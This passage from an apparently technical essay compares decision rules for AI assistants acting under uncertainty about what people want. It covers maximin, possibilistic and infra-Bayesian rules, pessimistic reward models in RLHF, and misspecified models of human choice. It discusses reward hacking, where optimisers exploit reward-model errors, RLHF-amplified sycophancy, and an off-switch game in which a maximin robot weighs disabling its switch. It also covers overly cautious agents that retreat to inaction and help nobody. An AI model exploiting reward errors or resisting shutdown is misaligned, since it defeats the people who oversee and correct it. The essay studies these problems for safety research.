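Maximin doesn't reliably favour inaction. Suppose the assistant also considers that the person may be about to give the computer away, in which case leaving the records on it would be worth −700. Archiving the files then becomes the maximin choice, because its worst-case loss of 500 is the smallest of the three. The choice depends on comparing the losses from a court order and a careless gift, even though no one thinks either is likely.

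### Ties that hide a better action

The possibilistic criterion limits the veto, but it is coarse. With plausibilities of 4, 3 and 2, deleting, archiving and leaving the files all score 2. The criterion can even give an action and a clear improvement on it the same score. Suppose the assistant can copy the files before deleting them, which raises the satisfaction grade under θ3 from 0 to 2 and changes nothing else. Deleting still scores 2 with or without the copy, because the limited plausibility of θ3 keeps it from pulling the score below 2.

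Ben Amor, El Khalfi and colleagues call this the drowning effect in *Lexicographic Refinements in Possibilistic Decision Trees*, where they measured how often it matters. They generated 100 random decision problems for each length from two to seven stages and compared the original criteria with refined versions that break ties. A strategy that was best under an original criterion was also best under its refinement in at most 82 per cent of cases, and the share fell as the problems got longer.

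How the assistant breaks ties can matter a great deal. Weng discusses a proposal to apply the pessimistic criterion first and use the optimistic one to break ties. In the file example, the assistant would then delete the files, because deletion has the highest optimistic score. *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty* (Fargier and Sabbadin, 2003) instead refines the pessimistic comparison itself.

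Their method gives each action a pair of grades for every hypothesis, consisting of the hypothesis's reversed plausibility and the person's satisfaction. Here the larger grade comes first:

| Action | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Archive | (3, 0) | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Leave | (2, 0) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |

The assistant compares two pairs by their larger grades and, if those are equal, by their smaller ones. It compares two actions by their worst pairs, then by their next-worst pairs, until it finds a difference. Archiving beats deletion because its worst pair is (2, 1) and deletion's is (2, 0). The original criterion uses only the larger grade in the worst pair, so all three actions tie at 2. Making the free copy is also worthwhile under the refinement, because it improves deletion's worst pair to (2, 2).

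The refined rule is more decisive but not always more careful. Deleting the files and leaving them have the same worst pair, but the next-worst pair is (3, 1) for deleting, which beats (2, 1) for leaving. So if the archive were unavailable, the assistant would delete the files.

### Widely spaced numbers

Fargier and Sabbadin also showed that their refinement is equivalent to expected utility with widely spaced numbers. Ben Amor and colleagues give a condition for how far apart the numbers must be. For a single decision with three hypotheses, the square of each number must be more than three times the next number down. The numbers 1, 0.1, 0.001, 10<sup>−7</sup> and 0 satisfy this condition.

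In the file example, we can use these numbers as weights for the plausibility grades from 4 down to 0. The weights for θ1, θ2 and θ3 are then 1, 0.1 and 0.001, which correspond to probabilities of about 90.8, 9.1 and 0.09 per cent. The same numbers can measure harm, with 1 for a satisfaction grade of 0 and 0 for a grade of 4:

| Action | Harm under θ1 | Harm under θ2 | Harm under θ3 | Expected harm |
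|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0 | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1 | 0.00091 |
| Archive | 10<sup>−7</sup> | 0 | 0.1 | 0.00009 |
| Leave | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00100 |

The ranking is the same as before, with archiving first, deletion second and leaving the files last.

This result considerably weakens the case against expected utility. An assistant that follows the refined rule obeys the sure-thing principle and acts as if it had probabilities, so its designer can no longer object to averaging as such, only to particular numbers. But the designer doesn't have to defend exact values, because any numbers far enough apart lead to the same choices. Fargier and Sabbadin argue that the rule therefore remains qualitative, since an assistant can apply it by comparing grades without arithmetic.

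But the wide spacing is a strong assumption about what people want. With the numbers above, leaving the files alone is as bad as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing needed records. Someone who thinks a cluttered disk is much less serious than that risk has to change the grades, since moving the numbers closer together would break the equivalence.

The refinement also loses an advantage that possibility measures had over uniform priors. Suppose two hypotheses are fully plausible. One action gets grades of 1 and 3 under them, and another gets 2 and 1. Both actions have a worst grade of 1, so the refined rule compares their second-worst grades, 3 and 2, and chooses the first action. If a designer splits the first hypothesis into two equally plausible variants, the grades become 1, 1 and 3 for the first action and 2, 2 and 1 for the second. The second-worst grades are now 1 and 2, so the rule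 chooses the second action, although nobody has learned anything about the person.

### When asking is worth the trouble

Often the assistant can simply ask. Suppose it can ask which of the three actions the person wants and then carry out the answer. If the answer is correct, asking is worth 10 under θ1, 8 under θ2 and 0 under θ3. The following comparison is an original calculation rather than a published result. It uses the invented payoffs of the file example, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 for expected utility:

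| Rule | Best score without asking | Score if asking is free | Score if asking costs 1 | Asks if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 6.1 (archive) | 9 | 8 | 2.9 |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 4 (archive) | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Maximin | 0 (leave) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

If asking carries no penalty, maximin ranks it level with leaving the files alone. A designer could break this tie in favour of asking, because asking is never worse than leaving the files alone and is better under θ1 and θ2. If asking carries any penalty, this argument fails. In the worst case, the person wanted the files untouched and the question wasted time, so a maximin assistant leaves the files alone without asking. Assistants that use expected utility or minimax regret still ask.

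The same problem affects the off-switch game. A maximin robot has no reason to disable its switch, but it is indifferent between waiting for a human's decision and switching itself off. If waiting is even slightly worse, the robot switches itself off, so it remains under human control but doesn't help anyone.

A maximin assistant does ask for help when it has no safe default. Suppose the disk is nearly full, so leaving the files alone is worth −5 under θ1. The worst results are then −60 for deleting, −2 for archiving, −5 for leaving and −1 for asking with a penalty of 1, so the assistant asks. Whether it asks therefore depends on how bad it is to do nothing, not on how much it could learn.

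Worst-case reasoning over a credal set avoids most of this problem. If the probability of θ3 is at most 5 per cent and that of θ2 is 25 per cent, the lower expectation of asking, with a penalty of 1, is 8. The assistant would leave the files alone rather than ask only if its credal set included a probability above 87.5 per cent for θ3.

The pessimistic possibilistic criterion is less helpful. Asking gets satisfaction grades of 4, 4 and 2, so it scores 2, like the other three actions. The refined rule does select asking, because the worst pair for asking is (2, 2). But a five-step scale can't represent the burden of a brief interruption well. If the burden is too small to change a grade, the assistant treats questions as no burden at all and may ask far too many. If it lowers every grade for asking by one, the refined rule selects archiving the files without asking.

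Minimax regret also has a weakness here, because people sometimes give the wrong answer. If the assistant treats a wrong answer as possible but assigns it no probability, the worst case is that the person needs the records but tells it to delete them. The largest regret from asking is then at least 60, so the assistant archives the files instead. A designer can avoid this by assigning a probability to errors but not to the value hypotheses. If 1 per cent of answers are wrong, each wrong action is equally likely, and asking itself adds 1 to the regret, the largest expected regret from asking is only 1.31.

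### Pessimism in language models

Developers of language models already use milder forms of pessimism, mainly to stop a model from exploiting errors in the reward model that scores its answers. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the early work. Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The two pessimistic methods reduced the exploitation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions, but found that reward models can share the same errors and that the lowest score can work worse than the average when the models are few or too similar.

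*A Unifying Lens* shows that all three methods are limits or approximations of a single formula:

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here r is the reward, which varies between the reward models, and E is the average over them. The larger β is, the less an imaginary adversary can shift the weight towards low scores. Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 1 and the other two give it −1, so the average is 0.6. The formula gives about 0.57 when β is 10, 0.18 when β is 1 and −0.84 when β is 0.1. As β approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score, and only in that limit can a single low-scoring model fully determine it. Hahami and colleagues consider the lowest score appropriate when the reward model could be wrong by almost any amount.

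Subtracting a penalty for disagreement is a good approximation when β is large, but when β is 0.1 it gives this answer a score far below −1, lower than any of the ten models gave it.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tests a penalty that needs only one reward model. A language model writes N answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the program picks the one with the highest score. As N grows, the program becomes more likely to find an answer that scores well only because the reward model is wrong about it. Yu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. A large prediction error means an answer is unusual, and the program subtracts a multiple of this error from the answer's score.

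They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tried it on harder mathematics and on other reasoning tasks. With 512 answers to choose from, the percentages of correct final answers were:

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

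On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy by almost ten percentage points. Part of this gain came from preventing a decline, since the reward model alone reached 79.3 per cent at its best N, only 3.3 points below the 82.6 per cent reached with the penalty. On the other two tests, the program did best when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer, which resembles a maximin assistant's retreat to a safe default. This helps when the reward model is badly wrong, but only if typical answers are reasonably good.

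Too much caution can also exclude good answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that their pessimistic method doesn't get worse as the number of sampled answers grows, whereas ordinary best-of-N selection eventually does. But Yu and colleagues consider the method too conservative in practice, because it penalises unusual answers whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them.

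The clearest evidence of a cost comes from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They trained a reward model to give low scores to the answers that an optimiser would pick, while still fitting people's recorded preferences. They then used it to train a language model with one billion parameters to summarise texts. The usual safeguard in such training is a penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour. Another language model compared the summaries with human ones and preferred the trained model's summaries in these percentages of cases:

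| Reward model | With the usual safeguard | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2 | 7.2 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 | 40.8 |

The pessimistic reward model made the usual safeguard unnecessary, but performed barely better than an ordinary reward model with that safeguard. Caution clearly helps when nothing else limits the optimiser, but adding more can make results worse. Combining the pessimistic model with the safeguard lowered performance by about four or five percentage points.

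Pessimism can also make mistakes harder to correct. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested a grid world in which the designer's reward wrongly penalised visits to some squares with tomatoes. The learner eventually performed almost perfectly, but it needed more human comparisons than when the designer's reward was too optimistic, probably because an agent that avoids something good gives people few chances to notice the mistake.

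None of these experiments tested whether a pessimistic model asks better questions, but some older evidence is discouraging. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving used disagreement between reward models to decide which comparisons to ask people for, and did no better than choosing at random. The disagreement was only weakly related to the models' errors, partly because the models all came from the same language model. An assistant that asks only when its reward models disagree would miss the errors they share.

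### Sunstein on maximin

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has considered when regulators should use maximin under Knightian uncertainty, including for the risks of AI. The philosopher John Rawls had defended the rule for situations in which people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and face other options that could have intolerable outcomes. Stephen Gardiner based a precautionary principle on these conditions and added that the threats must be realistic.

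Sunstein notes that the rule risks being trivial under these conditions, since anyone would pay a dollar to remove a possible catastrophe. Real precautions are often expensive. A society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything it has on preventing them, leaving nothing for extremely bad hazards that are 90 per cent likely. Sunstein rejects the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion, because it presupposes the probabilities that people lack. But he thinks the case for maximin depends on how much worse the worst outcome is and how much people give up to avoid it.

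In the file example, deleting the files gains at most 10 compared with leaving them alone and could lose 60, so maximin is reasonable in ruling out deletion. Maximin also rules out archiving the files, and this is unreasonable because archiving gains 6 or 8 and could lose only 2, also compared with leaving them alone. A designer could use maximin for irreversible actions and another rule for everything else.

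The best reply to Sunstein's test is that it requires a trustworthy estimate of what people would give up. A regulator can debate that estimate in public, but an AI system makes its own, and a powerful optimiser tends to find plans whose benefits it has overestimated. Under a rule that ignores benefits, an imaginary gain can't justify a terrible risk. This is a good reason to set a strict limit on a few irreversible actions, but a weaker reason to use maximin everywhere, because the system also estimates the worst cases. A mistake there can block useful actions or hide a real danger.

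### An experiment that could settle the matter

The experiments on language models compare ways of scoring answers, and the calculation about asking uses invented numbers. A better test would give several assistants the same tasks, the same value hypotheses and the same fixed penalty for asking questions, and vary only the decision rule. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft building game could be a starting point if some actions could not be undone. Several engineers would independently choose the probabilities, plausibility grades and utilities before seeing any results, and the test would include some people who want things that none of the engineers had thought of.

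If assistants that maximise expected utility helped as much as the others and caused serious losses no more often, whichever engineer's probabilities they used, designers would have little reason to accept the drawbacks of worst-case rules. If their losses depended heavily on which engineer chose the probabilities, and assistants that minimise regret avoided those losses without asking more questions or helping less, designers would have a strong reason to do without probabilities.

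## What each representation learns from human feedback, and what happens when its model of people is wrong

An assistant that starts with doubtful probabilities or grades can improve them by watching the person, if its update rule lets evidence accumulate. Suppose it waits ten days before touching the old files, and sees the person open one of them every day. People who need their records do this slightly more often than people who don't, say with a 40 per cent chance on any day under θ3 and a 30 per cent chance under θ1 or θ2, so each sighting is weak evidence for θ3.

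### Ten weak signals

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. Each sighting therefore multiplies the odds of θ3 by 4/3.

Possibility theory has two counterparts. Sabbadin (2013) explains that in both, the possibility of "A and B" is a combination of the possibility of A and the possibility of B given A. One version combines them by taking the smaller grade and the other by multiplying. *Graphical readings of possibilistic logic bases* (2013) pairs the minimum with ordinal scales and the product with numerical ones. The product-based rule for an observation o is:

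π(θ | o) = π(o | θ) · π(θ) / max<sub>θ′</sub> (π(o | θ′) · π(θ′))

The division returns the most plausible hypothesis to the top grade. The min-based rule gives each hypothesis the smaller of π(o | θ) and π(θ), then raises the hypothesis with the highest result to the top grade and leaves the others unchanged.

Let θ1, θ2 and θ3 start with the grades 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and let a sighting have a possibility of 1 under θ3 and 0.75 under the other two, which is the same ratio as before. For probability, θ1 and θ2 start at 70 and 25 per cent:

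| Representation | θ3 at the start | After one sighting | After ten sightings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 6.6% | 48% |
| Credal set | 1% to 5% | 1.3% to 6.6% | 15% to 48% |
| Possibility, product-based | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| Possibility, min-based | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Set of hypotheses without weights | included | included | included |

Under the product-based rule, θ3 becomes the most plausible hypothesis, while θ1 drops to 0.56 and θ2 to 0.28. Under the min-based rule, nothing changes, even after a thousand sightings. A grade under this rule can only stay the same, fall, or jump to the maximum. θ3 could reach the maximum only if a single observation had a possibility of at most 0.1 under both θ1 and θ2.

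On the five-step scale, the min-based rule can even raise the plausibility of the wrong hypothesis. Suppose θ1, θ2 and θ3 start at grades 4, 3 and 2, and a sighting has grade 4 under θ3 and grade 3 under the others. θ1 and θ2 then tie for the highest result, and the rule raises both to the top grade, so evidence for θ3 makes θ2 fully plausible.

*A Principled Analysis of Merging Operations in Possibilistic Logic* (2013) traces the difference to the merging operations. The minimum of two equal grades is that same grade, so many weak sources that agree count for no more than one. Multiplying the grades instead lets agreeing sources reinforce each other. But *Possibilistic logic bases and possibilistic graphs* (2013) notes that the product is not compatible with a finite scale, and Sabbadin concludes that the minimum is the only choice in a purely ordinal framework. An engineer who adopted possibility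 theory to avoid numbers therefore needs them after all for the assistant to learn from repeated feedback.

The min-based rule does have one advantage, which is that it can't count the same evidence more than once. If the person opened a file every day because of a single two-week task, the ten sightings are little more evidence than one, but a Bayesian who treats them as independent will count the same evidence ten times. Bayesians can avoid this by modeling the dependence between observations, but they have to suspect it first.

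The simplest way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution separately. The engineers who put θ3 between 1 and 5 per cent would now put it between 15 and 48 per cent. If the set contains every possible distribution, weak signals don't narrow the range of probabilities, because some distributions start with a probability so close to 1 for one hypothesis that the evidence barely changes it. An unweighted set of utility functions shrinks only when an observation contradicts a member, so opening a file, which contradicts none of the three hypotheses, leaves the set unchanged.

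### Keeping to a plan

Updating a credal set one distribution at a time can also make an agent abandon its own plan. Ellsberg's urn, for example, holds 100 red balls and 200 that are green or blue in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn. If it's blue, the agent wins a dollar whatever it does. If it isn't, the agent is told so and then bets on red or green to win a dollar.

Before the draw, planning to bet on green has the better worst case. The agent would win on green or blue, which has a probability of exactly two thirds, whereas the plan to bet on red might win only a third of the time. Then the agent learns that the ball isn't blue. If it updates each distribution separately, the probability of green could be anything from zero to two thirds, and that of red is at least one third. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent prefers it and breaks its plan.

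The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by carrying forward the value of the branch that the observation ruled out. Aryal and colleagues write it, before a final rescaling, as:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

L is 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for the rest, and g gives the value of each history. The last term is the value the agent expected from the histories it can now rule out. If the urn holds k green balls, this term is (200 − k)/300, the chance of winning on blue. A bet on green adds k/300, so the total is two thirds whatever k is. A bet on red adds one third, and its total can fall as low as one third, when k is 200, so the agent still bets on green. Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent rule in 1993. With only one distribution, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

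This consistency has a drawback for an assistant learning what someone wants. The formula contains g, so what the agent believes after an observation depends on how valuable the other branches would have been. If the value of a history depends on θ, the assistant can't update on an observation until it has worked out how much the person would have valued outcomes that didn't occur. Bayes' rule and the two possibilistic rules don't need this information.

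### A coin that defeats Bayes' rule

All these rules work on a list of hypotheses that somebody wrote down. The guarantees for Bayesian learners require a "grain of truth", meaning that the true hypothesis has a probability above zero, however small. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* shows what can happen without one.

A learner watches a coin and assumes that the flips are independent, with some fixed but unknown bias. It starts out treating all biases as equally likely. Its probability that the next flip is heads is then one more than the number of heads so far, divided by two more than the number of flips. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, this settles at one half, which is the best approximation available to the learner. But Gelb also considers a coin that gives one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, doubling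 the length of each run:

| After a run of | Total flips | Learner's probability of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 heads | 31 | 67% | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 63 | 34% | 64 heads |
| 64 heads | 127 | 67% | 128 tails |
| 128 tails | 255 | 33% | 256 heads |

At the end of each run, the learner assigns a probability of about two thirds to the side that is about to stop coming up, and it favours the wrong side for roughly the first third of every run. It also becomes more confident as the flips accumulate. After 255 flips, it estimates the bias at 33 per cent with a standard deviation of about 3 points. By the end of the next run, its estimate has moved by more than eleven of those standard deviations.

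After the run of 32 tails, the learner gives eight heads in a row a chance of about one in 2,800, so a designer who monitored such surprises would soon see that the model was wrong. The model would be easy to fix by adding the hypothesis that each flip tends to repeat the last, which would predict this coin well, but somebody has to think of that hypothesis. A person whose habits change in longer and longer phases, such as someone who keeps everything during a project and clears out between projects, could mislead an assistant in the same way.

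Gelb, like Aryal and colleagues, thinks that no agent can fully model a world that contains it. A commenter replied that a learner doesn't always have to simulate what it learns about. It may be able to tell two functions apart with one well-chosen question, even if both are too hard for it to compute in general. Another commenter accepted this but thought such cases were rare in practice.

### Declining a losing bet

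Gelb's second example has two yes-or-no questions, each with a 50% chance of yes. Omega, a skilled predictor, chooses which question to ask. The other player can bet on yes, bet on no, or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins $1.10, and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian who assumes his bets don't affect the answers. He expects to gain 5 cents a round, so he bets. But Omega foresees his bets and, whenever it can, picks a question he will get wrong. Bob has only a one-in-four chance of being right about both questions, so he loses 47.5 cents a round on average.

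Ingrid's credal set includes every way Omega's choice of question might depend on the answers. Every pair of bets she considers has an expected loss under some distribution in the set. Refusing is worth zero, so she refuses.

Bob could also escape if he considered that Omega's choice depends on how he will bet. That is natural to suspect of a skilled predictor, though Gelb regards it as postulating an odd causal structure. Ingrid's caution would make her refuse even if Omega chose the question by tossing a coin, and she would then miss a gain of 5 cents a round. Her set includes the damaging distribution, which protects her even if she never learns that it is the true one.

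### The 2026 experiment

Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian ones on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms". They first checked that the infra-Bayesian agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian one when it has a single distribution, and the results matched in four test problems.

In the next problem, one arm pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and the probabilities can change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm because its worst case is better. The agent had lower worst-case regret than Bayesians who were each certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. These are weak baselines, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent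 would stay with that arm even if the first one kept paying more, because its beliefs allow for an adversary luring it into switching.

The most informative experiment contains a trap. One arm pays 1 with a probability of 0.7 and the other with a probability of 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a safe world that is all. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The Bayesian agents have a prior probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent puts no weights on "safe" and "risky", but uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is better. When both kinds of agent always choose the arm that currently looks best, the results are:

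| Agent | Share of worlds that are risky | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Bayesian with a prior of 99% | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 99% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| Bayesian with a prior of 1% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In risky worlds, a Bayesian agent with the right prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian agent, while a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior did far worse. Thompson sampling, in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its beliefs, lowered the badly wrong Bayesian's median regret only to about 595. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent kept avoiding the better arm, so its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian's.

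The regret figures are consistent with 100 pulls per run and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. On those assumptions, the trap arm is worth 0.4 more than the other arm in a safe world and 9.6 less in a risky one. Once a Bayesian knows which arm is which, it avoids the trap arm if it thinks the probability of a risky world is above 4 per cent. A Bayesian with a 50 per cent prior would have been cautious too, but the published table includes only priors of 1 and 99 per cent.

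The Bayesian agent that failed also had the true hypothesis in its prior. It gave risky worlds a probability of 1 per cent, and after a single catastrophe it could tell that it was in one. The experiment is good evidence that a very wrong prior is dangerous when a mistake does serious harm, but it doesn't test what happens when the prior leaves out the true hypothesis.

Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to what it expects the agent to do. Their agent chose the best strategy at every level of the predictor's accuracy, but it knew the rules and payoffs in advance and had nothing to learn. None of the experiments involved learning what a person wants, because the agents always knew how much each outcome was worth.

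### Matolcsi on what infra-Bayesianism guarantees

In *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, David Matolcsi concluded that the general provable guarantees for such agents are "pretty weak" when the truth is not among their hypotheses, although they improve on the classical ones.

A classical learner can do well under every hypothesis on its list and still behave foolishly after one particular sequence of observations. If every hypothesis assigns that sequence an extremely low probability, the foolish behavior hardly lowers the learner's expected performance. But the real world may produce the sequence for a simple reason that is not on the list. In Matolcsi's example, the sequence has a 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by any square larger than 1) and a 0 everywhere else.

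Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, or laws, can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. One law requires a sequence to have a 0 at every position divisible by 4 or 9 and allows anything elsewhere. If 1s are harmful, the worst case under this law is normally a 1 at every remaining position, or about 67 per cent of all positions. The square-free sequence also obeys the law, but has a 1 at only about 61 per cent. If the agent reacted foolishly to that sequence, an imagined adversary bound by the law could choose it and do more harm through the agent's mistakes than it lost by using fewer 1s. An agent that does well under the law therefore can't react this way.

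The protection fails when things go unexpectedly well. Matolcsi describes an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns its hand and assumes that everything else is as bad as possible. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin in its pocket. The worst possible world would not include this much good luck, even if the luck led the agent to touch the stove, so the agent has no plan for this situation and might as well touch it. Matolcsi calls the story somewhat unfair, because a law that explained most of the good events would remove the problem.

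One proposed fix adds laws that limit how bad the rest of the world can be on average. Matolcsi objects that such a law has to specify a period for the average, and that an environment whose good and bad phases keep getting longer, much like Gelb's coin, can violate the law whatever period it specifies. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) has since added hypotheses to the theory that make a prediction about only one recommended action in each situation. Such partial hypotheses would suit an assistant, which could learn that losing tax records always upsets this person without a complete theory of what the person wants.

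### Misreading how people choose

Even with the correct utility function on its list, an assistant can draw the wrong conclusion because its model of how people choose is wrong. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option form of Boltzmann rationality, in which only the difference between two answers' scores matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, considers people who pay more attention to some comparisons than to others. The log odds of their choice are:

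ℓ = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the real difference in value, β is how attentive the person is, and η is any bias towards one answer, such as a preference for familiar formats. If people split evenly between two answers, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that few people notice. The data look the same in both cases, but the second is more dangerous.

In one of Xing's examples, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. People notice the gap between B and C easily but often miss the others. They might prefer A to B and A to C 60 per cent of the time each, and B to C 88 per cent of the time. The majority is right in every comparison, yet the fitted scores put B above A because B beats C by such a large margin. More data of the same kind won't correct this. A prior can't recover the truth from comparisons alone either, because many combinations of value, attention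 and bias fit the same choices equally well.

A purely ordinal learner, which uses only the majority's choice in each comparison, would do better here. If people have no bias, the majority chooses the better answer however little attention they pay, so this learner ranks A first. It still wouldn't learn how much better one answer is than another, and a bias in η could make its ranking wrong too.

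Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. No set of scores can reproduce cycles like those in Condorcet's paradox. Cyclic patterns made up 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5 per cent that chance alone would produce on average, so the effect is real but small. In the example with A, B and C, the share is about 31 per cent. Xing also points out that mixing votes from different people can create cycles without any lack of attention. A consistent bias, such as one towards concise answers, creates no cycles, so the absence of cycles wouldn't prove that the scores are right.

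Other recent work finds similar reversals. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case with four answers in which one group of answers tends to beat the other but gets a lower average score from the fitted model. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) studies direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If the language model can't represent the true reward, the outcome depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. Training can then reverse a preference or make the model worse on average than before.

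People may also be unsure what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare AI answers. Four times per person, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked and asked them to justify it. They missed 91 per cent of the swaps. This suggests that many of these preferences are weak and that asking people for reasons is a poor way to check them. The 91 per cent figure is not an error rate for ordinary data, where nobody swaps the answers.

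Wu then reversed some of the labels in the data used to train reward models. With 10 per cent reversed, the models' accuracy at predicting comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer would probably not notice. Wu had to reverse between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. Reversing the closest 30 per cent of comparisons almost eliminated the signal, but most of it survived when the clearest 30 per cent were reversed. People are most likely to err on close comparisons, so designing a learner to assume evenly spread errors is too optimistic.

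### How far a small error spreads

An imperfect model of people is tolerable if small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred values. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who choose with some randomness. It shows that if such a person behaves as though they had a slightly different reward function, the learned one carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. If the learner is wrong only about how random the person is, it infers the right rewards multiplied by a constant. The best action then stays the same, provided that actions are compared only by the learned rewards. An assistant that also weighs those rewards against a fixed penalty for asking questions would ask too often or too rarely.

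Earlier work was less encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. They also examined errors in parameters such as the discount rate. Most algorithms assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, but a large body of research suggests that they don't, as Skalse and Abate note in their longer study.

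*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that however close the assumed model is to a person's real behaviour, there is a case in which the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half of the largest possible value. The proof constructs this case by changing the person's behaviour at exactly the actions the learner happened to see, which is unlikely to occur naturally. The paper also proves an upper bound under a smoothness condition, which roughly means that people never become less inclined to choose an option when it becomes more valuable. The expected squared error is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the model and the real behaviour, where c measures how sharply behaviour singles out one reward function. In simulations and with real people playing a lunar landing game, small model errors did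 not lead to large reward errors.

These results are compatible because one kind describes the worst case and the other describes errors that people plausibly make. But some plausible errors are not small. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examined robots that are wrong about which options a person had. The assistant that saw someone archive a folder became 98 per cent sure of θ2 because it assumed that the person could have deleted the folder just as easily. If the person's employer had disabled deletion, the observation gives no evidence about whether θ1 or θ2 is true. In the paper's most extreme case, the robot mistakes the person's feedback for the worst they could have given and learns the opposite of what they want. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating short-sighted and otherwise irrational people as Boltzmann-rational reduced the accuracy of the inferred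 rewards much more than the irrationality itself did.

### When the truth is outside the set

A cautious rule can't compensate for a missing hypothesis. Suppose the owner of the old files wants them handed to a successor, which none of the three hypotheses allows for. If archiving moves the files to a drive that the successor can't reach, it might be worth −40. Minimising regret over θ1, θ2 and θ3 guarantees that archiving falls at most 4 units short of the best action under any of them, but here it falls at least 40 units short of leaving the files alone. An agent with a credal set does no better if every distribution in the set gives the successor zero probability. The same problem arises with a possibility distribution that omits the successor, or a vector of utilities with no entry for colleagues.

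Theorems about pessimism in language models depend on the same condition. The main guarantee that Xu and colleagues prove for their pessimistic reward model assumes that the true reward is in the class of reward models being considered. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that this matters so much during training because a reward model can predict all the existing comparisons well and still be unreliable for the unusual answers that optimisation finds.

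Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often optimising a wrong reward first raises the true reward and then lowers it. This happened in 19.3 per cent of their experiments, which used small simulated environments. They derived a rule that provably stops optimisation before the decline, and a method that maximises the worst-case reward. The stopping rule requires the designer to set a limit on how far the true reward can be from the one in use. If that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

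Some learners can at least detect that their model of people is wrong. Adam and Destercke's possibilistic program detected this when no hypothesis kept a high grade, and a Bayesian program can track surprises, as with Gelb's coin. A warning is useful if the assistant then stops and asks, but it doesn't show what the person wants.

### Does a wider set help?

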